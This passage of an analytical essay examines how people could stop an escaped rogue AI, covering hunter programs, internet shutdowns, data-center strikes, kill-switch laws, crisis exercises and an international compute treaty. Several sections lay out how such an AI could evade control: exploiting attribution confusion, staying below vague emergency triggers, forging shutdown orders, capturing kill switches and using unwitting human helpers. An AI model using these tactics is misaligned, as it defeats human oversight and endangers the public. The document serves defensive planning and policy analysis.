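Vermeer's third option is to release two kinds of specialized programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI runs on and use up the processing power on useless calculations. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

The vermin would need to break into computers and keep adapting to the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch, so that people could get their computers back afterward, but the AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, which suggests that people would release the vermin only in a desperate situation.

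A hunter AI would need to be strong enough to defeat an adaptable rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that kept the hunter safe might also make it lose. But people could give the hunter entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power on machines it had broken into.

Such programs would draw on humanity's greater resources, and Vermeer thinks they are relatively more likely to succeed than the other two options, though they are still speculative. They would also return the conflict to a contest of hacking skill, where the rogue AI is supposed to be strongest, and a hunter program that shared the rogue AI's goals could join it.

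The three options can also interfere with one another. A hunter needs working computers and a network to reach its target, and a pulse or an internet shutdown could take away both. Vermeer suggests releasing the hunters first, then using a shutdown to limit any further spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. That order would give the AI more time to spread while people found out whether the first measure was working.

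### Measures that hurt people more than the AI

Some measures harm the defender more than the AI, which is the most important lesson from Vermeer's paper for the dispute about larger action spaces. Shutting down the root name servers is the clearest example. Vermeer calls the name system "a solution to a human problem". People need names because they can't remember strings of numbers, but an AI can store the numbers. The United States could arrange this shutdown more easily than any other, but it might do little to the AI while cutting off the people trying to organize a response.

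In the gate game, the patrol always caught the ram, and only the patrol's cost limited its value. An internet shutdown could be worse, because it might also weaken every defense people tried afterward. Engineers need the internet to share instructions, governments need it to confirm what is happening abroad, and hospitals need it to order supplies.

Recent accidents give some idea of how much people depend on these systems. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* describes outages in November 2026 that affected Microsoft 365, airlines, banks and the National Security Agency. Attempts to repair software flaws appear to have caused these outages. In both cases most of the internet still worked, which it wouldn't in a global shutdown.

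A good shutdown measure would take away something the AI needs much more than people do. Large clusters of AI chips are a promising target, since most people could manage without them for a week more easily than without electricity or the internet. But this difference shrinks as hospitals, banks and power companies hand more of their work to AI, so the same shutdown that would be a nuisance now could become a disaster in a few years.

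### Sabotage and strikes on data centers

Another approach is to attack the computers before an uncontrollable AI exists. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a deterrence system they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligent AI, because the rival might succeed or lose control of the AI.

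The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training, continue with cyberattacks on power or cooling, and end with strikes on data centers. If governments expected this response, they would have a reason not to make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to understand the possible steps of escalation in advance, and companies to build data centers in remote places, where strikes would endanger fewer people.

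The proposal avoids several problems with fighting an escaped AI. The targets are large buildings, the opponent is a government that can be deterred, and the dangerous AI has not had a chance to copy itself. The proposal is therefore a way to prevent the conflict in the main example, but it offers little help once the conflict has begun.

Critics ask how a government would know when to act. AI improves gradually, and a decisive advance in software might look like ordinary work from outside. A government could wait for certainty and act too late, or act early and attack over a false alarm. Supporters reply that nuclear deterrence has also survived unclear thresholds, and that spies can learn a lot by hacking a company or recruiting its employees. That reply is stronger for projects with thousands of staff than for a small, secret team whose AI does most of the research.

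Another objection is that strikes destroy hardware but leave knowledge intact. A state could store copies of its model elsewhere, spread training over several sites or put its data centers underground. Supporters can answer that repeated delays might be enough to persuade a government to negotiate, even if sabotage doesn't end a project permanently. But sabotage could also lead the government to hide its next project better.

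The gravest worry is war, and an article by Zachary Burdette and three colleagues, summarized in a RAND newsletter, lists preventive attacks among six ways AI could contribute to one. Burdette and his colleagues consider a major war unlikely, partly because nuclear weapons discourage aggression. But if fear of nuclear retaliation would stop a government from bombing a rival's data centers, the rival has less reason to take a threat to bomb them seriously. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable, though sabotage is less certain to work.

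*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors preparing for a rival's advances over trying to restrict them. The strategy is to make the systems around AI more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities. This avoids starting a war to prevent a danger that might never arrive. But it leaves rival projects running, so it does less to stop one of them from losing control of its AI.

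Strikes have a more basic limit against an AI that has already escaped. Vermeer briefly considered attacks on power stations and computing facilities but left them out of the main analysis because they would be hard to scale up to the whole world. titotal's missile would work while the AI depended on one server farm with a known address, but in a cooperative country the operator could usually switch that server farm off. A missile is most useful when the server farm is in a country that refuses to shut it down, but using it there is also most dangerous.

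### What preparation would change

Everyone involved already knows about these options, although hunter programs are still only an idea. A rogue AI would know about them too, since people have published them, so the options have to work against an opponent that expects them. The main tests are therefore speed and cost.

| Option | Usable in time today? | Affordable? | What preparation could change |
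|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one program | Yes, if someone notices | Yes | Better alarms and regular practice |
| Cut power to one data center | Perhaps, if people know the site | Usually | Switches that also cut backup power |
| Set off nuclear pulses | Probably not | Only as a last resort | Warnings to other nuclear powers, but little protection for the grid |
| Disrupt routing or name servers | Perhaps, with the operators' help | Only in an extreme emergency | Agreements with operators, and separate emergency communications |
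| Disconnect cables and exchange points | No, except in part | Only in an extreme emergency | Built-in ways to disconnect quickly |
| Release hunter programs | No | Unknown | Years of development and testing |
| Strike data centers | Only at known sites | Perhaps not, if it risks war | Agreed steps of escalation and remote sites |

Preparation can also let people act on weaker evidence. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, s the chance that a shutdown prevents the catastrophe, L the loss from the catastrophe and C the cost of the shutdown. On average, shutting down is worthwhile if p·s·L is greater than C, or

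p > C / (s·L).

Suppose the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Isolating one data center early does 1 unit of harm and works 90% of the time, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. A later internet shutdown does 100 units of harm and works 20% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. If preparation halved the shutdown's harm and doubled its chance of success, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. The numbers are invented, and a real shutdown might also weaken later defenses, but the example shows the problem with waiting. The evidence improves as the AI spreads, but the remaining options do more harm and are less likely to work.

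Gruetzemacher makes a similar case for investing in food supplies, medicines and spare power. Leaders who know that people can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time, so a store of insulin could indirectly help defend against a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible ability to survive shutdowns might deter an AI from trying to take over. That depends on the AI caring about its chances of success and understanding the preparations.

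Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, for accidents in which nobody is deliberately evading control. They can react faster than a committee and reset quickly after a false alarm. They are less effective against an adversary, which could learn what triggers them and then avoid triggering them or do so on purpose.

Built-in kill switches raise the same concern. The German broadcaster DW explains that a proposed US law would have companies disable or throttle a rogue system's processes instead of installing a physical switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes such requirements as dangerous themselves. A central switch does give an attacker something valuable to capture, especially if hospitals and power companies depend on the systems it controls. Separate switches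 for different sites would limit the damage, but people would have to operate all of them in an emergency.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed making AI chips that run only with a valid license. Any copy of an escaped AI that needed these chips would lose computing power when the license expired, even if nobody knew where the copy was. But Axios notes that existing versions of the mechanism would need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to cooperate to put it in all advanced chips. Older chips without it could keep running for years.

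People can also practice for such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss courses of action and recommend a response. Officials can learn from such rehearsals which decisions would take them too long in a real emergency.

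*Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that even faster shutdown mechanisms may help only a little, because an AI's abilities could grow quickly or people could notice too late. That is a good reason not to rely on shutdown alone, but such mechanisms may still be worth building. A shutdown that takes minutes can reach an AI while it is on its first few machines, but if shutdown takes days, the AI may already be on thousands.

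## Law, alliances and other institutional countermeasures

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI escaped tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut its power both quickly and lawfully. If the company running the data center refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court while the AI kept running.

Getting a court order, freezing a bank account and canceling a contract are institutional options, meaning actions that work only because other people go along with them. As the arming claim would predict, nobody needs to be brilliant to think of these options. But they mostly act on the people and companies around an AI, so they constrain the AI only while it needs them.

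### What an AI would need from people

In the hacking scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent runs on rented computers, creates accounts under its owner's billing arrangements, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. A company could refuse to deal with it at each of these points. An AI also generally can't sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name, so it needs a person or firm to do it, and a court can give them orders.

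Suppose an AI runs on 1,000 chips rented at $3 an hour each. The rent comes to $72,000 a day, so a bank that freezes the AI's money can eventually stop it without knowing where the chips are. But the freeze doesn't stop copies running on stolen computers, because there is no rent to pay for those.

| Option | Effect while the AI needs people | Effect once it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Deny it money, contracts and legal standing | It can't pay for servers, chips or repairs | Almost none |
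| Use emergency powers over computing | Companies have to stop running it | Officials can only authorize force against its sites |
| Share monitoring | Its purchases and break-ins leave records in many places | People may still notice its power use or construction |
| Make agreements in advance | No country gives it shelter | Governments can fight it together sooner |

An AI's dependence on people would probably decline gradually. It could stop paying for computing power once it could steal it, but it would need chip factories and power stations run by people for much longer. Institutions would therefore lose leverage over its daily operation sooner than over its growth.

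People can also restrict an AI before they have any reason to suspect it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends limiting an AI's affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and its permissions (its authorizations to use them). For example, a bookkeeping system could be allowed to read invoices but not pay them. However, owners have a commercial reason to allow more, since a system that can also pay the invoices saves them more work.

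### An order that took effect within hours

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly an emergency power over computing can work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, received at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

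The order relied on export law, which the government had never before used to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks export law plausibly covers a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It is less clear that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet is receiving an export.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, a security expert who reviewed the research for Anthropic concluded that the order harmed US cybersecurity by depriving defenders of a tool for repairing software.

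Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the government first restored access for selected trusted partners. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the government lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after the letter.

The order worked quickly because one company controlled access to both models and obeyed. An escaped copy on somebody else's servers would not have obeyed, and the order might have taken the best tools away from the people hunting for it that evening. The case is therefore weak evidence that a government could stop a rogue AI, though it is good evidence that a government can stop a cooperative company.

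### Emergency plans without triggers

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how ready governments were for a rogue AI. It found no agreement on which warning signs mattered most and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommended a shared definition, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and regular exercises at AI companies.

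Governments have since made more progress on reporting than on response. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens after a report. A presidential order of June 2, 2026 created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and a voluntary review of leading models before release, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

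In November, a panel of experts recommended that California go further. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) adds that the state could limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

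Even if a report is due within 48 hours, an AI that takes 13 minutes to send a copy of itself, as in the earlier example, could make more than 200 copies, one after another, before the deadline. Such reports can help other companies recognize a similar attack, but the company where the escape begins has to stop it without waiting for officials.

Congress is considering similar powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A Democratic and a Republican representative introduced the bill in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In November, another group of representatives outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

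None of these proposals was law by November 23. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the published summaries don't say what evidence would count as an emergency. Vague wording makes it harder for an AI to stay just below the threshold, but it also lets officials and companies argue about the threshold while the AI spreads. Colgan and colleagues add that the proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would stop it.

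The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that China became the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level when it listed AI security in its national emergency plan of February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says the plan builds on an emergency system from the early 2000s that assigns responsibilities and moves resources quickly. Such a system may shorten the time between an alarm and an order, but someone still has to raise the alarm.

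AI companies have been holding rehearsals too, though mostly for the aftermath of a disaster. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) summarizes an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for how the public and Washington might turn against them after one, most likely a cyberattack. These rehearsals may prepare a company for the political backlash, but they don't teach anyone to contain an AI.

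### Fifty players and an unexplained attack

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put people in charge of the response. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them from the most senior ranks, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group played the president's top national security officials and had two hours.

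In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

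The players' choices in the first turn depended mostly on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. Players thought these responses were incompatible, because a country can't easily mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

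A simple model shows how a rogue AI could gain from uncertainty about whether it or China is guilty. Suppose mobilizing against China is worth 10 if China is guilty and −30 if an AI is, while cooperating with China is worth −20 if China is guilty and 10 if an AI is. Strengthening defenses at home is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability that China is guilty, mobilizing is worth 40p − 30 on average and cooperating is worth 10 − 30p. Mobilizing is therefore better than strengthening defenses only if p is above 75%, and cooperating is better only if p is below 33%. With these invented numbers, an AI could delay both of the stronger responses just by keeping officials unsure, without convincing anyone that China did it.

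The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure better, isolating data centers that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But fear of further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive action before they knew who they were fighting.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. Officials would have to know which machines existed, which were vulnerable, and whom to call at each company, including foreign manufacturers. In the second turn, the players looked for ways to counterattack, from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulses. Some wanted to ask civilians to destroy dangerous devices, but others objected that people might smash equipment the country would need for its recovery.

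The exercise ended with recommendations, so it could not test whether any of them would have worked. The scenario was also hard because the AI had spread worldwide before anyone identified it, which helps explain why many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The difficulty of attribution is a more reliable finding, because it came up in all four groups and doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

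### Humanity is not one player

Game theory usually treats each side as a single decision maker, but humanity consists of many governments, companies and people with different interests. An option is weaker when many of them must agree to it than when one of them can use it alone. If a measure needs the consent of ten governments, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, it goes ahead only 35% of the time. If the AI can lower one government's chance of agreeing to 10%, by bribing a minister or offering a better deal, the measure goes ahead only 4% of the time.

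Letting any six of the ten governments authorize the measure can help. The chance that at least six agree is 99.8%, and it is still 85% if the AI has completely won over three governments. This works for decisions, such as whether to declare an emergency, but not for measures that all ten governments have to carry out, because the AI may need only one country to hide in.

Letting any one government act alone would be fastest, but a single mistake or corrupted official could then cause a disaster. Dividing power also helps the defenders because an AI that captures one official can't call off the whole response. Schelling argued that being unable to back down can be an advantage, and this applies here if the AI knows that no single official can stop the response.

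The agencies of a single government can also disagree, as can its courts. Early in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. By September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklisting despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). A judge struck down the blacklisting on August 27 (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but a federal appeals court upheld it four weeks later (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

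As far as anyone knows, no AI caused these disagreements, but a capable AI could delay a decision just by giving each side better arguments.

Disagreement among people who all want to stop an AI may be easier to overcome than a conflict of interest. In the exercise, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China once they knew an AI was responsible. But a government that expected to benefit from the AI, or thought the AI would hurt its rivals more, might prefer to wait.

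### An agreement drafted before anyone wants it

Governments can save time by negotiating before a crisis. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties that officials draft in advance and keep ready until events create support for them. Such an agreement gives governments a new option, because none of them can create an inspection system overnight. Chatham House also recommends back channels between governments, which the players in all four RAND groups wanted with China.

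The most detailed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building a superintelligent AI until it is safe to do so.

The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers can use to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval from coalition authorities for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and the authorities would monitor those runs. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

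Members would have to find existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. This chip limit would make secret training slow but not impossible. Assuming that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 hidden chips would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and about two years to reach the upper one.

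The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what 3,900 do today. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

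States that joined would gain the right to check on one another and a shared basis for acting against violators. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means. They could also lift the restrictions if researchers built a record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The list of chips may be the most useful part for the main example, because investigators looking for a rogue AI could start with the monitored facilities, where inspectors would already be on site. But the agreement mainly limits training and lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained an AI that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be much more intrusive.

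Verification is difficult because neither side would believe the other's list of chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have physical access, and intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips using sales records and electricity use. They argue that tracking only new chips wouldn't be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A country could also break the agreement openly, and because it would still have its chips, the others might have little time to respond. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

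Incentives may be the larger problem. Suppose a government gains G by cheating successfully and loses S if others catch it, which happens with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay if

d > G / (G + S).

Under an agreement not to build superintelligent AI, if the gain from cheating successfully is nine times the loss from being punished, inspectors have to catch more than 90% of cheaters to deter cheating. But a government that expects a superintelligent AI to escape its control has nothing to gain from building one, so it has little reason to cheat even if the inspections are poor. The agreement is therefore easier to enforce among governments that already believe in the danger than among those that expect to benefit from building one.

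Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. They think leaders would act if they understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risk people accept from other technologies. That argument won't persuade a leader who thinks the chance is much lower, or who expects a rival to cheat. Scher and colleagues propose adopting the agreement in stages, starting with transparency, which would at least let governments learn how well verification works before they rely on it.

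Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong against critics who would let the race continue, but weaker against those who favor more modest regulation.

### What an AI could do with the same institutions

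Institutions also give a challenger options. An AI with money can hire people who never learn who their employer is, and the law will usually protect their contracts until somebody proves that something is wrong. It can rent computers through a company whose lawyers can contest a shutdown order. It can offer a small country cheap medical research in return for electricity. None of these actions requires superhuman ability, but an AI unusually good at persuasion would get more out of each.

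An AI could use the defenders' emergency powers against them. In June 2026, a complaint from one trusted partner led the government to order a shutdown, and within a day many cybersecurity teams had lost a tool they relied on. To weaken those teams, an AI could try to provoke a similar order with a misleading report, or forge an order. Faster procedures would make this easier, unless companies had a reliable way to check where an order came from.

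An AI that works through people also risks exposure. If it needs 50 helpers and each has a 2% chance of reporting something suspicious, the chance of at least one report is 64%. Helpers who know nothing are less likely to report it, but they are less useful for anything that looks strange or illegal. Governments can make reports more likely by rewarding people who come forward.

Defenders can also change the rules, as in the proposed response to the banknote forgers, while an escaped AI can at first only exploit existing rules or persuade the people who write new ones. The defenders' advantage shrinks if officials start relying on the AI's advice on what the rules should be.

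### Depending on the system that has to stop

The Pentagon's attempt to drop Claude is the best evidence so far of how dependence on an AI model slows efforts to stop using it. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model that the US military could use in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Meanwhile, the military kept using them in the war on Iran.

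In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that just starting the transition from its existing tools would take more than a month (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch, while others planned to return to Claude once the dispute ended. One contractor said that career technology staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

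Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon stopped using Claude only in October. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, it missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, including a Palantir software platform that sorts and analyzes intelligence.

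Carrying out an order from the president took about seven months, even though rival companies offered substitutes and nobody was accusing Claude of sabotage. In an emergency, the Pentagon could presumably have acted much faster and accepted the damage. But officials would have had to weigh that damage during a war, with many of their own staff arguing against them.

The June order took effect in hours because Anthropic withdrew the models itself and didn't have to wait for users to replace them. Both models were also new, so few organizations could have come to depend on them.

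The earlier calculation of when a shutdown is worthwhile also shows how dependence on a data center can delay one. In that calculation, isolating one data center did 1 unit of harm, so officials could justify it if the alarm had more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. If many hospitals and utilities came to rely on that data center and the harm rose to 20 units, the threshold would rise to 2.2%. Officials would have to wait for better evidence, which would give the AI more time to spread.

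Organizations can reduce this problem by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure, and by practicing without the AI. Bureau of AI recommends that organizations record how to disable each important system, how long that takes and what stops working afterward, and then test the procedure. A substitute helps only if it doesn't share the fault that made the shutdown necessary.

Using a shutdown power also affects who it can reach next time. CEPA argues that the June order showed allied governments that relying on American AI leaves them dependent on decisions made in Washington. If they respond by running their own models on their own computers, they will be safer from a mistaken US order. But more governments will then have to agree when an AI does need to be stopped everywhere.
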